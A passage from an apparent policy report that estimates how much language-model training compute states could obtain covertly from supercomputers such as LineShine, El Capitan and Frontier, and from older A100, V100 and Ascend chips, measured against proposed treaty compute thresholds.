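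The same team ran MatRIS-MoE on the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer (CNIS), which has 45,056 GPU-like accelerators in 5,632 nodes. It reached 1.05 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 35.5% of the FP32 peak. LineShine was slightly faster, but only because the task required FP32. Each CNIS accelerator can perform 470 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, which gives the machine a 16-bit peak of about 21 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 21,400 H100-equivalents. CNIS should therefore be much faster than LineShine for language models. At 40% utilisation, which nobody has demonstrated on it in 16-bit training, CNIS would need about 137 days to perform 10^26 FLOP.

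CNIS also shows that the public rankings are incomplete. Its 64-bit peak is about 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. An HPL score of less than a third of that would have earned tenth place on the June 2026 list, but CNIS is not in the top ten. Submission is voluntary, and according to a second Tom's Hardware article, China stopped submitting its fastest systems around 2021. LineShine had been in development since 2023 when it appeared on the list.

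The team fully trained only the smallest version of MatRIS-MoE, with 1.1 billion parameters, and used the larger ones to measure speed, so neither result comes from a completed large run. The longest full-machine test on LineShine ran for 1,000 steps, which took about two and a half hours after 24 minutes of start-up.

### Two earlier machines

China trained at this scale on a CPU supercomputer several years before LineShine. In 2022 Zixuan Ma and colleagues described BaGuaLu, a system for training mixture-of-experts models on the New Sunway supercomputer. BaGuaLu reached 1.0 × 10^18 FLOP/s in mixed precision on a model with 14.5 trillion parameters, only a small part of which are active at a time. The paper was about speed and capacity, and did not present a finished model of that size.

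BaGuaLu used more than 37 million cores, or about 96,000 nodes. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) gives the 16-bit peak of a New Sunway node as 55 trillion FLOP/s, which puts BaGuaLu's utilisation at about 19%. It reached this even though each group of 256 nodes shares only 48 links to the rest of the machine. At the same rate, the machine would perform 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days and take a little over three years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

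Fugaku-LLM was a smaller project, but it produced a complete language model. A group of Japanese universities and companies, together with the research institute RIKEN, released it in 2024. It has 13 billion parameters, and the developers trained it on 380 billion tokens using 13,824 of the nearly 159,000 nodes of Fugaku, RIKEN's supercomputer in Kobe. The token count gives the total:

6 × (1.3 × 10^10) × (3.8 × 10^11) ≈ 3 × 10^22 FLOP

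This is three times the strictest treaty limit mentioned earlier and about a thirtieth of the 10^24 limit. Fugaku's processors have HBM and wide vector units but no matrix units, and the nodes that trained the model had a combined 16-bit peak of only about 185 H100-equivalents. The developers had to adapt standard training software to the machine and reported making its matrix multiplication six times faster. LineShine could repeat the training run in about five and a half hours at the rate Zhang and colleagues measured.

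### Ninety days on LineShine

If a state gave LineShine over to a single language model for a quarter of a year, at the measured training rate it would get

(1.54 × 10^18 FLOP/s) × (7.78 × 10^6 s) ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

At 40% utilisation of the full machine, the total would be

0.4 × (10.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s) × (7.78 × 10^6 s) ≈ 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP

A run of 10^26 FLOP, the upper bound for most of the 2026 Claude models, would take about 750 days in the first case and 265 in the second. The table also gives an intermediate estimate, which assumes that a language model could match MatRIS-MoE's share of peak performance. It includes the benchmark score as an upper limit.

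| Basis of the estimate | Rate, 10^18 FLOP/s | Total in 90 days | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth-observation run | 1.54 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 75 days | 750 days |
| 24% of 16-bit peak | 2.6 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 44 days | 440 days |
| 40% of 16-bit peak | 4.4 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 26 days | 265 days |
| HPL-MxP score | 7.9 | 6.2 × 10^25 | 15 days | 146 days |

A language model trained today would probably fall between the first two rows. BaGuaLu, the Earth-observation run and MatRIS-MoE all reached between 15% and 25% of peak, although between them they used two machines, different number formats and very different models. Forty percent would be unprecedented for training on a CPU supercomputer. Dongarra reports that LineShine's optimised matrix routines can reach more than 40% of the matrix units' peak, but a full training run would average less unless those routines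 improve.

Training speeds on LineShine may well improve. The machine is new, and two separate teams made their training code five to ten times faster on it within a short time. A state that planned to use such a machine for months would have good reason to spend more effort on speeding up its code than researchers writing a paper. However, nobody has published a training run lasting weeks on LineShine. It can at least handle other long jobs, since Dongarra describes a completed turbulence simulation of 1.5 million steps.

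At the speed researchers have already measured, one LineShine could pass the proposed treaty limit of 10^24 FLOP in about a week and the 10^25 FLOP threshold that Anthropic recommends in two and a half months. A model near the 2026 frontier would be much harder to train. To reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, a state would need about eight such machines at the measured speed, drawing around 350 megawatts, or three machines at 40% utilisation. LineShine has less than 1% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, so it could not keep up with a developer that trains openly on the largest AI clusters.

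The CPU design compares worst on electricity use. Running LineShine for 90 days at 42.2 megawatts would use 91 gigawatt-hours. Repeating the training of Apertus, the 70-billion-parameter model from the previous section, would take LineShine about 51 days and 51 gigawatt-hours at the measured rate, roughly ten times what the GPU modules used. The GPU figure leaves out the rest of the data centre, so the real ratio is somewhat lower. For a state that already owns and powers the supercomputer, however, the main loss is computing time that scientists would otherwise have used.

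### Could CPUs replace GPUs?

Soon after LineShine appeared on the list, three prominent supercomputing researchers, Jack Dongarra, Torsten Hoefler and Satoshi Matsuoka, asked whether this kind of processor could make GPUs unnecessary. Their paper *Do We Still Need GPUs?* proposes rethinking AI and scientific computing around CPUs with matrix units. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) describes a July revision of that paper with evidence from Fugaku and the LX2.

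Dongarra's report on LineShine gives the clearest technical case for this design. CPUs can now include matrix units and HBM, which once required a separate accelerator. One processor can prepare data, run a simulation and train a neural network on the results without copying everything between a CPU and a GPU. Dongarra expects scientific work to increasingly combine these steps. LineShine's software also supports PyTorch, the most common framework for training neural networks, so researchers can move existing programs to it without rewriting them from scratch.

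The design also appeals to China because it does not depend on Nvidia's chips or software. According to The Express Tribune (2026), experts thought LineShine's first place had more to do with Beijing's wish to show self-sufficiency than with its position in AI.

Matsuoka was more cautious about matrix units in an earlier interview with The Next Platform. He said that programs that simulate physics directly rarely use dense matrix arithmetic because of the physics itself. He saw a possible but then unproven use for matrix units in training neural networks to imitate these simulations. LineShine's list of applications suggests that this use has since become important, but it doesn't show that CPUs are the best place for the matrix units.

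The measurements so far favour GPUs for AI training. An LX2 draws about as much power as an H100 but has a quarter of its 16-bit peak, and in the Earth-observation run it used a smaller share of its own peak than a well-run GPU cluster does. Tom's Hardware, in its second article, calls LineShine a champion at 64-bit arithmetic but not a leading machine for AI training, and cites its fourth place on HPL-MxP. It is also doubtful that CPUs are simpler to program than GPUs. To make the LX2 fast, both training teams had to decide which data to keep in HBM and when to move it, much as a GPU programmer does. RIKEN, whose Fugaku is the best-known CPU-only supercomputer, announced in 2025 that Fugaku's successor would combine Fujitsu CPUs with Nvidia GPUs.

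Some of this disadvantage comes from software and may shrink, but the difference in peak performance per watt comes from the chip itself. A designer could narrow that difference by giving the CPU larger matrix units for 16-bit numbers and less circuitry for 64-bit ones, but the chip would then be an AI accelerator that can also run an operating system. GPUs are likely to remain the better choice for those who can buy them and are free to use them.

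A state that wants to train secretly under a treaty may be willing to use ten times as much energy if the efficient chips are under inspection and the CPUs are not. LineShine is therefore a problem for any agreement that lists only GPUs and AI accelerators, even if Dongarra and his co-authors are wrong about the wider market. A definition based on performance, like the one in US export rules, could cover the LX2 whatever its makers call it.

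## Scientific supercomputers with accelerators

Most large scientific supercomputers get nearly all their speed from accelerators. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) counts 291 machines with accelerators among the 500 on the November 2026 TOP500 list. Many use the same chips that AI companies buy, or closely related ones, so a treaty that tracked AI accelerators would probably cover them. The risk is that a state declares such a machine for scientific use and then trains AI models on it. El Capitan in California has the same peak 16-bit speed as about 45,000 H100s, and half of the machine could perform 4 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days.

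### The main machines

The TOP500 list does not state how many accelerators a machine has, but it counts the parallel processing blocks inside each GPU as cores, so the number can be worked out. Each Grace Hopper module in Germany's JUPITER has 72 CPU cores and 132 of these blocks, and TOP500 lists 4,801,344 cores for the machine:

4,801,344 ÷ (72 + 132) = 23,536 modules

The same method gives the table's counts for El Capitan, Frontier and LUMI. *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (Goto, Ibeid and colleagues, 2026) gives Aurora's configuration, and Zhou and colleagues give the configuration of CNIS, the Chinese machine from the previous section. The 16-bit peaks are these counts multiplied by the manufacturers' ratings. The HPL-MxP scores come from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) for June. The top ten of the main list stayed the same in November.

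| Machine | Accelerators | 16-bit peak, 10^18 FLOP/s | H100-equivalents | HPL-MxP, 10^18 FLOP/s | HPL (64-bit), 10^18 FLOP/s | Power, MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan (US) | 45,000 AMD MI300A | 44 | 44,600 | 16.7 | 1.81 | 29.7 |
| Aurora (US) | 63,744 Intel GPU Max | 30–53 | 30,000–54,000 | 11.6 | 1.01 | 38.7 |
| JUPITER (Germany) | 23,536 Nvidia GH200 | 23 | 23,500 | 7.9 | 1.00 | 15.8 |
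| CNIS (China) | 45,056, maker not named | 21 | 21,400 | – | – | – |
| Frontier (US) | 38,416 AMD MI250X | 15 | 14,900 | 11.4 | 1.35 | 24.6 |
| LUMI (Finland) | 11,664 AMD MI250X | 4.5 | 4,500 | 2.35 | 0.38 | 7.1 |

Aurora's throughput is given as a range because its GPUs run well below their top clock rate under heavy load. Each GPU would reach 839 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 at the maximum clock rate of 1.6 GHz, and about 472 trillion at the base rate of 0.9 GHz. Goto and colleagues measured 139 trillion FLOP/s in FP64 on one node with six GPUs, or 23 trillion per GPU. This is less than half of the 52 trillion that the maximum clock rate would allow. The lower end of the range is therefore more realistic, and the estimates below use it.

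These machines have good networks. JUPITER has about 200 gigabits per second per module, half as much as the AI data centre in the first section. If it trained the 300-billion-parameter model with 128 modules per copy and 16 million tokens per batch, the arithmetic for one update would take about 3 seconds at 40% utilisation. Averaging the gradients would take another 0.4 seconds, and good software can do much of that during the backward pass.

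### Why 64-bit rankings put machines in the wrong order

The ratio of 16-bit peak to HPL score is about 5 for LineShine, 11 for Frontier and 24 for El Capitan. LineShine ranks first on the TOP500 list, but because of its low ratio it has fewer H100-equivalents than JUPITER, which ranks fifth with less than half of LineShine's HPL score. Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place with 14,400 H100s, has almost the same 16-bit peak as Frontier but only 41% of its HPL score.

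Newer AI hardware does even worse in a 64-bit ranking. SoftBank's CHIE-4 in Japan has about 4,100 Nvidia B200s, equivalent to about 9,300 H100s. It ranked 21st in June, ten places below LUMI, which has half as much 16-bit capacity. Nvidia's B300 has about a fiftieth of an H100's 64-bit speed, because AI developers have no use for 64-bit circuits. A large cluster of B300s could train a frontier model and still get a very poor HPL score.

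HPL-MxP ranks the machines better, but still imperfectly. LineShine and JUPITER score almost the same, at 7.9227 and 7.9221 × 10^18 FLOP/s, although JUPITER's 16-bit peak is twice LineShine's. Frontier's score is more than three quarters of its peak, while JUPITER's is about a third. Some of this variation comes from how much effort each team put into tuning the benchmark. Aurora's score rose by 9.8%, from 10.6 to 11.64 × 10^18 FLOP/s, between May and November 2024. Using more nodes accounts for about 3 percentage points of that increase. Most of the rest probably came from using the AMX matrix units in Aurora's CPUs for the parts of the calculation that the GPUs do not handle.

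The benchmark also slows down as it runs, because the part of the matrix still to be processed keeps shrinking. Near the end the GPUs have little left to multiply, so they spend much of their time waiting for data from other nodes. Training doesn't slow down this way, because every update involves the same amount of arithmetic. An HPL-MxP score is therefore a less dependable upper limit on training speed for GPU machines than it was for LineShine. At 40% utilisation, which good GPU clusters reach, JUPITER would train at about 9.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which is higher than its benchmark score.

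### Trillion-parameter tests on Frontier

*Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which runs Frontier, tested whether a scientific machine without Nvidia chips could train very large language models. The team first had to adapt the standard training software, Megatron-DeepSpeed, which was written for Nvidia GPUs. They converted the Nvidia-specific code with an automatic tool. Some components normally compile during training, but this failed on AMD's software, so the team had to build them in advance.

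Dash and colleagues calculate that training a model with a trillion parameters takes at least 14 terabytes of memory. Each MI250X card contains two chips that software treats as separate GPUs, with 64 gigabytes each, so a single copy of the model needs at least 219 of these GPUs. The team combined several methods of dividing the work. Tensor parallelism splits each matrix between GPUs, which must exchange results within every layer. The team advises keeping it within the eight GPUs of one node, where the links are fastest. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of GPUs a few consecutive layers and passes small portions of the batch (micro-batches) from group to group. Data parallelism runs several copies of the whole model on different text.

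Some groups in a pipeline are idle at the start and end of each batch. With p groups and m micro-batches, the idle fraction is roughly p/m. If each layer is split across eight GPUs and the model's 128 layers form 64 groups, one copy takes 512 GPUs, and six copies fill the 3,072 GPUs in the largest test. To keep the idle time below 5%, each copy needs about 1,300 micro-batches per update. If each micro-batch is one text of 2,048 tokens, the six copies together process about 16 million tokens per update, a normal batch size for a large model.

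The team reached 38% of peak speed with a model of 22 billion parameters, 36% with 175 billion and 32% with a trillion. Speed per GPU did not fall when they added GPUs and enlarged the batch in proportion. When they added GPUs but left the batch size fixed, the trillion-parameter model kept 87% of its speed per GPU.

These were speed tests, and the team did not train the models to completion. The largest test used 384 nodes, about 4% of Frontier, and ran at roughly 0.19 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Dash and colleagues estimate that training a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens requires 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. That would take 20 years at the tested rate, but all of Frontier could do it in about 300 days at the same utilisation.

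### Larger runs since then

Two weather and climate projects have since trained on nearly whole machines. In *AERIS*, Hatanpää and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a weather-forecasting transformer on 10,080 of Aurora's 10,624 nodes. They sustained 10.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s in mixed precision, nearly 90% of the machine's HPL-MxP score. In *ORBIT-2*, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 8,192 nodes of Frontier to train a transformer that adds fine detail to coarse climate data, and sustained up to 4.1 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

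Both teams ran at these scales to measure speed, so neither rate comes from months of uninterrupted training. But the runs show that a 16-bit transformer can keep an entire national supercomputer busy, and a language model consists mostly of the same operations. At the AERIS rate, Aurora performs 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP in an hour, more than Fugaku-LLM's entire training run.

Complete language models have been trained on smaller shares of public machines. *Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality* (Luukkonen et al., 2024) describes a Finnish and English model trained on 128 nodes of LUMI. Training its 34 billion parameters on a trillion tokens took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Apertus, the Swiss model from earlier sections, took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, more than thirty times as much. It was trained on 4,096 of the roughly 10,400 Grace Hopper modules in Alps, at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre.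 Training took an estimated 90 days, so it averaged 0.87 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

| Training run | Machine and nodes | Sustained rate, 10^18 FLOP/s | Share of 16-bit peak | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion-parameter test, 2023 | Frontier, 384 | 0.19 | 32% | Speed test |
| ORBIT-2, 2025 | Frontier, 8,192 | 4.1 | 33% | Speed test |
| AERIS, 2025 | Aurora, 10,080 | 10.2 | 36% (at base clock) | Speed test |
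| Poro 34B, 2024 | LUMI, 128 | – | – | 2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Apertus 70B, 2025 | Alps, 1,024 | 0.87 | 21% | 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP |

The difference between Apertus and the speed tests is probably typical. A short test can run on healthy nodes after engineers have finished tuning, whereas a full run loses time to faults, restarts and slow storage. About 21% seems a cautious assumption for a covert run on one of these machines, and 40% an optimistic one.

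### How much of a shared machine a state could use

Even teams seeking the highest possible benchmark score can rarely use every node. Aurora's HPL run used 9,234 of its 10,624 nodes, or 87%, and its HPL-MxP run used 9,500. Goto and colleagues report that engineers test the network and nodes before a large job so that they can leave out slow or unstable ones. At this size, node failures and memory errors are likely within hours, and one fault can end the whole job. A brief network problem that delays one node can also hold up thousands of others. Training software can recover by reloading the last saved copy of the model, but it loses the work done since then.

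The machines are also busy. The US Department of Energy allocates about 60% of the time on Frontier and Aurora through INCITE, a yearly competition open to researchers worldwide. The rest goes to the department's own priorities and to projects chosen by the laboratory directors. On LUMI and JUPITER, roughly half the time goes to the European Union's supercomputing programme and half to the host country or a group of countries. Frontier's queue rules have limited even the largest jobs to 12 hours, so a long training run has to save its progress, stop and queue again. Goto and colleagues note that Aurora's operators have submitted no new full-machine benchmark since November 2024 because they now reserve such time for science.

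A government that is breaking a treaty could override these rules, and the main drawback would then be the research it displaces. Half of Frontier for 90 days is about 10 million node-hours. A typical INCITE project on Frontier gets between half a million and a million node-hours a year, so 10 to 20 large projects would lose a full year's allocation. Their researchers, many of whom work at foreign universities, would want to know why.

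El Capitan is different because it is used mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. It sits on a classified network, and only people with security clearance use it. Diverting half of the machine would delay weapons research, but few outsiders could notice. China's CNIS has published little about its users.

There is precedent for using a large part of a national machine for three months. The 4,096 modules in the Apertus estimate are about 39% of Alps, and the Swiss centre provided them openly for a public project. The table shows what half of each machine could do in three months.

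| Half of the machine for 90 days | At 21% utilisation | At 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Aurora | 2.5 × 10^25 | 4.7 × 10^25 |
| JUPITER | 1.9 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| CNIS | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Frontier | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| LUMI | 3.6 × 10^24 | 7.0 × 10^24 |

Five of the six would pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold that Anthropic recommends, even at the lower utilisation, and all six would pass the proposed treaty limit of 10^24. None would reach 10^26, the upper bound for most of the 2026 Claude models. A state could reach 10^26 by using more of the machine or running it for longer. Using all of El Capitan, this would take 66 days at 40% utilisation, and using half of it would take about 250 days at 21%.

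### The gap between public machines and private clusters

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, including scientific machines with AI accelerators. Epoch AI now maintains the data. Companies owned 40% of the computing power in the dataset in 2019 and 80% in 2025. The largest private systems grew 2.7-fold a year and the largest public ones 1.9-fold. In March 2025 the leading system was xAI's first Colossus site, with 200,000 AI chips. El Capitan, the leading public machine, had 22% of Colossus's performance.

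By late 2026, El Capitan has about 3% of the capacity of Colossus 2, and all six machines in the first table together have about 10%.

Most of this is due to differences in spending. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware in the first Colossus cost about $7 billion, while El Capitan cost around $600 million. *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy's new machine, Lux, is one of two that AMD is developing under a $1 billion deal. Lux uses AMD's MI355X accelerators and entered the November list in 14th place. Public centres also replace a large machine only every five years or so, after a long tender, whereas AI companies keep adding chips to the same site. Scientists still need 64-bit arithmetic, so public buyers pay for circuits that AI companies would rather leave out.

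If a treaty shut down or monitored the private clusters, even a national supercomputer with 3% of the largest cluster's capacity could be among the most powerful computers still available for secret AI training.

### What the TOP500 leaves out

Only 27 new systems joined the TOP500 in November 2026, 5.4% of the list and the fewest in its history, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The combined HPL score of all 500 machines rose by only 4.4% in six months. ServerNews attributes the slowdown to a mature market. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links it to AI data centres taking the new hardware, which seems the better explanation given how fast those data centres have grown. Much computing power is being added worldwide, but little of it is going into machines whose owners submit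 scores to the TOP500.

Submission to the TOP500 is voluntary, so most AI companies don't submit results. Aurora's HPL run had to solve about 29 million equations, which took around 4.4 hours at the speed it reached, after months of tuning. *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) calls this a distraction for the owner of a private cluster. If Eagle's score per GPU held at larger sizes, 200,000 H100s would reach about 7.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s on HPL, more than three times LineShine's result. The first Colossus site had 200,000 chips of roughly this class in March 2025, but it is not in the top ten.

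China's entries are even less informative. TOP500 reported in June 2025 that the number of Chinese machines had dropped from 63 to 46, with no new ones, and by November 2026 it was down to 18, against 163 for the United States. This is probably because old machines are dropping off the bottom of the list while their replacements go unreported. Reporting has not stopped entirely, since the November list includes one new Chinese system, a China Telecom cloud machine with MetaX accelerators.

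Like CNIS, the Sugon 8000 is publicly known but absent from the top ten, and it may be more powerful than CNIS. *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware* (Wang and Ma, 2026) describes a system that can link more than 100,000 Chinese accelerators and handle both high-precision simulation and the training of large models. More than 20 applications have already run on the full system. If its accelerators matched those in CNIS, 100,000 of them would amount to about 47,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than El Capitan. The TOP500 total is therefore best treated as a minimum estimate of a state's scientific computing capacity, and as a very low one for China.

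## Older data-centre accelerators

Data-centre owners replace their accelerators every few years, and many of the old ones still work. Nvidia's main generation is now Blackwell, and Epoch AI reports that its successor, Rubin, has recently started shipping. The A100, released in 2020, is two generations older than Blackwell. Nvidia has sold roughly 1.7 million A100s, and 100,000 of them could perform 5 to 10 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. The V100, from 2017, is much weaker and harder to train on, and estimates of how many survive range from a few thousand to 750,000.

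### The chips compared

The P100, from 2016, does 16-bit arithmetic on its ordinary cores, and Nvidia rates it at only 21 trillion FLOP/s. Matrix units raised the peak to 125 trillion in the V100, according to Nvidia (2019), and to 312 trillion in the A100. AMD's MI250X, the chip in Frontier and LUMI, is slightly faster than an A100. Huawei's Ascend 910B is newer but about as fast. Epoch AI puts it at 35% of an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, and the 16-bit ratio is probably similar. Huawei has sold several versions of the 910B, so its figures are approximate. The links column gives the total bandwidth, in both directions, between a chip and the others in its server.

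| Chip | 16-bit peak, trillion FLOP/s | Memory, GB | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | Links, GB/s | Power, W | Number equal to one H100 | Power of that number, kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia P100 | 21 | 16 | 0.7 | 160 | 300 | 47 | 14 |
| Nvidia V100 | 125 | 16 or 32 | 0.9 | 300 | 300 | 7.9 | 2.4 |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 40 or 80 | 1.6–2.0 | 600 | 400 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| AMD MI250X | 383 | 128 | 3.2 | 800 | 500 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
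| Huawei Ascend 910B | about 350 | 64 | 1.6 | 390 | 400 | about 3 | 1.1 |
| Nvidia H100 | 990 | 80 | 3.35 | 900 | 700 | 1 | 0.7 |

The P100 is too weak to add much covert training compute. Epoch AI's figures imply that only about 100,000 were ever in service, with a combined peak performance equal to that of about 2,200 H100s, or half that of the LUMI supercomputer.

The older chips fall further behind the H100 when developers train in 8 bits. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes 8-bit formats as now widely used for training at the major labs. An H100 runs FP8 at twice its 16-bit rate, but the V100 and A100 have no FP8 units. Matching the peak throughput of one H100 running FP8 takes more than six A100s or about 16 V100s.

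### Training without BF16

The V100's matrix units accept only one 16-bit format, FP16, while the A100's also accept BF16 (Nvidia, 2021). FP16 uses 5 bits for the exponent, which sets a number's size, and 10 for the digits. It can represent positive values from about 6 × 10^-8 to 65,504. BF16 uses 8 bits for the exponent and 7 for the digits, which gives it roughly the same range as a 32-bit floating-point number, from about 10^-38 to 10^38.

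Many gradients in a large model are smaller than 6 × 10^-8. In FP16 they round to zero, and the parameters they belong to stop being updated. Loss scaling prevents this by multiplying the loss, which measures the model's prediction error, by a large factor such as 65,536 before the backward pass. This multiplies every gradient by the same factor, so a gradient of 10^-8 becomes 6.6 × 10^-4, which FP16 can store. The software then converts the gradient to 32 bits, divides it by 65,536 and uses the result to update the 32-bit master copy of the parameter.

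If the factor is too large, some gradients exceed 65,504 and become infinite. The software checks for infinite values at every update. If it finds one, it discards the update, halves the factor and moves on to the next batch. After a run of successful updates, often 2,000, it doubles the factor.

Loss scaling works well on most models, but it can't widen the range of FP16. If the largest and smallest gradients are too far apart, no single scaling factor suits both. Loss scaling also doesn't stop intermediate values from overflowing during the forward pass. Developers can reduce the risk by lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, but the model may then learn less from the same amount of text. They could also train in 32 bits, but that would cut the V100's peak from 125 to 15.7 trillion FLOP/s.

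### Small memories and old software

During training, the 300-billion-parameter model from earlier sections would fill the memory of 60 A100s with 80 gigabytes each, or 150 V100s in the larger, 32-gigabyte version. The eight V100s that match an H100 have more combined memory and about twice the memory bandwidth. But splitting a model into more pieces adds traffic between chips, and the V100's links are slower.

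Software support is a smaller obstacle. In 2025 Nvidia dropped the P100 and V100 from version 13 of CUDA, the toolkit that programs use to run on its chips. A state could keep using an older version, but its engineers would have to adapt newer training methods themselves. For example, FlashAttention, a popular set of fast routines for one of the main steps in a language model, does not support the V100.

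### RedPajama-INCITE on Summit

*RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes a language-model project that ran into nearly all of these problems. The team rebuilt the training data of Meta's Llama models from Meta's published description, then trained its own models, called RedPajama-INCITE, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. It trained them on Summit, an Oak Ridge supercomputer with 4,608 nodes of six V100s each.

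The first difficulty was Summit's IBM Power9 CPUs, which use a different instruction set from Intel and Arm chips. PyTorch's developers had stopped supporting Power9 several versions earlier, so the team had to compile a recent version from source and assemble its own training software.

Each copy of the 7-billion-parameter model took 24 GPUs, or four nodes, with the layers divided into 12 pipeline groups and each layer split between two GPUs. Two 80-gigabyte A100s could hold the same model's parameters, gradients and optimiser data. Having six GPUs per node also makes it harder to divide the layers evenly. A typical model of this size has 32 layers, which divide evenly into 8 or 16 groups but not 6 or 12. With 12 groups, some GPUs process three layers and others two, and the GPUs with less work have to wait.

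The team used 512 nodes, enough for 128 copies of the model, and batches of 4 million tokens. Each copy therefore received about 31,000 tokens per update, or some 15 or 16 texts of 2,048 tokens. With so few micro-batches (m) for the number of pipeline groups (p), the shortcut p/m from the previous section no longer works. The full formula is

idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

With 12 groups and 16 micro-batches of one text each, GPUs would be idle about 41% of the time. Adding nodes would have increased the idle time, because more copies would have had to share the same batch. This fits Weber and colleagues' finding that they could not spread the work over more GPUs without enlarging the batch, which would have hurt learning. They also say Summit's slow interconnect limited the number of nodes, and other projects were using the machine at the same time.

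Without BF16, the team used FP16 with loss scaling and lowered the learning rate of the 7-billion-parameter model to 1.2 × 10^-4, less than half the rate Meta used for Llama-7B. After a trillion tokens, the model scored 4.1 points below Llama-7B on HELM, a broad collection of language tests. Weber and colleagues suspect that FP16 was partly responsible.

The evidence for that is weak. The team did not train a BF16 version for comparison, and the rebuilt dataset also differed from Meta's in ways nobody outside Meta could check. The model fell behind only on tests that compare the probabilities of right and wrong answers, and did about as well as the other models when it had to write the answer out. The 3-billion-parameter model, also in FP16, beat other open models of its size, though it was trained on roughly twice as much text.

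The larger run used 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, slightly more than Fugaku-LLM's, and a state would need to train on V100s at a far larger scale to get near the frontier. But V100s were once the standard chip for this work. OpenAI trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on them in 2020, and Epoch AI counts 68 notable models trained on V100s and 85 on A100s. A capable team could deal with the V100's handicaps but would lose some speed.

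### How many there are

Nvidia does not publish sales by chip, so the estimates start from its financial reports. Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides quarterly revenue from AI computing products among chip models, using the company's comments to investors, and then divides each model's share by its average price. The assumed price for A100s in 2022 and 2023 is $10,000 to $15,000. The Epoch AI sales table estimates that Nvidia sold about 896,000 A100s from February 2022 to the end of 2023. It also lists 121,000 A800s, the version Nvidia made for China after the US restricted exports of the A100.

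An older Epoch AI estimate, which covers the years before that, adds up the peak computing power of each generation in service. This works out to about 700,000 A100s by the end of 2021, and the two sources together give 1.7 million. For the V100, the older estimate peaks at about 880,000 in 2021.

The older estimate alone would give a much higher A100 total of almost 2.9 million. It implies that owners added about 1.7 million A100s in 2022. Nvidia's computing revenue that fiscal year was $11.3 billion, enough for at most 1.1 million A100s at $10,000 each, so a total of 1.7 million is more believable than 2.9 million. The V100 count may also be too high, because it came from the same method.

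Huawei's 910B adds a large and fairly new stock of chips. Most analysts put 2024 shipments at 400,000 to 450,000, although the Financial Times reported 200,000. Estimates for 2025 run from 152,000 to 350,000. If the total is between 550,000 and 750,000, these chips amount to about 200,000 to 270,000 H100-equivalents.

### How many are left

Epoch AI bases its assumptions about failures on two clusters. On Titan, an earlier Oak Ridge supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs, each GPU averaged 2.9 years between failures. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days, or about one every nine years per GPU. Not every failure destroys the chip, so both figures probably understate how long the hardware can last. Epoch AI mainly assumes five years, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, and tests three and nine years as alternatives.

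Cloud companies write off the cost of their servers over similar periods. As of 2025, Microsoft and Alphabet used six years and Meta five and a half, while Amazon had just cut the period for some of its servers from six years to five. Many servers stay in use after their cost is written off, and Summit ran for six years before Oak Ridge shut it down in 2024.

The table applies Epoch AI's three lifetimes to the sales estimates above, with each year's chips aged to December 2026.

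| Average life | V100s left | A100s and A800s left | Combined H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7,000 | 270,000 | 86,000 |
| 5 years | 100,000 | 980,000 | 320,000 |
| 9 years | 760,000 | 1.7 million | 640,000 |

The assumed lifetime changes the estimated number of V100s still working by a factor of about 100. It had little effect on Epoch AI's total for all Nvidia chips at the end of 2024, because most of those chips were new. That total ranged from 3 × 10^21 to 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s, depending on the lifetime assumed.

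Usage data suggest that three years is too short an estimate of how long the A100 stays in ordinary use. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts research papers that mention each chip. The A100's count was flat over the past year, at about 15,300, while the V100's fell by 34%. Researchers are giving up the V100, and five years may be a fair guess for such chips.

But a chip that nobody uses may still work. An owner can move old accelerators to lighter tasks, sell them through a broker, store them or scrap them, and there is little public information on how common each outcome is. Epoch AI notes that clusters going offline are harder to track than new ones, and that its data probably count some resold chips twice. For covert training, the relevant number is how many chips still work, which is probably closer to the nine-year case, minus whatever owners have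 scrapped.

### 100,000 chips for 90 days

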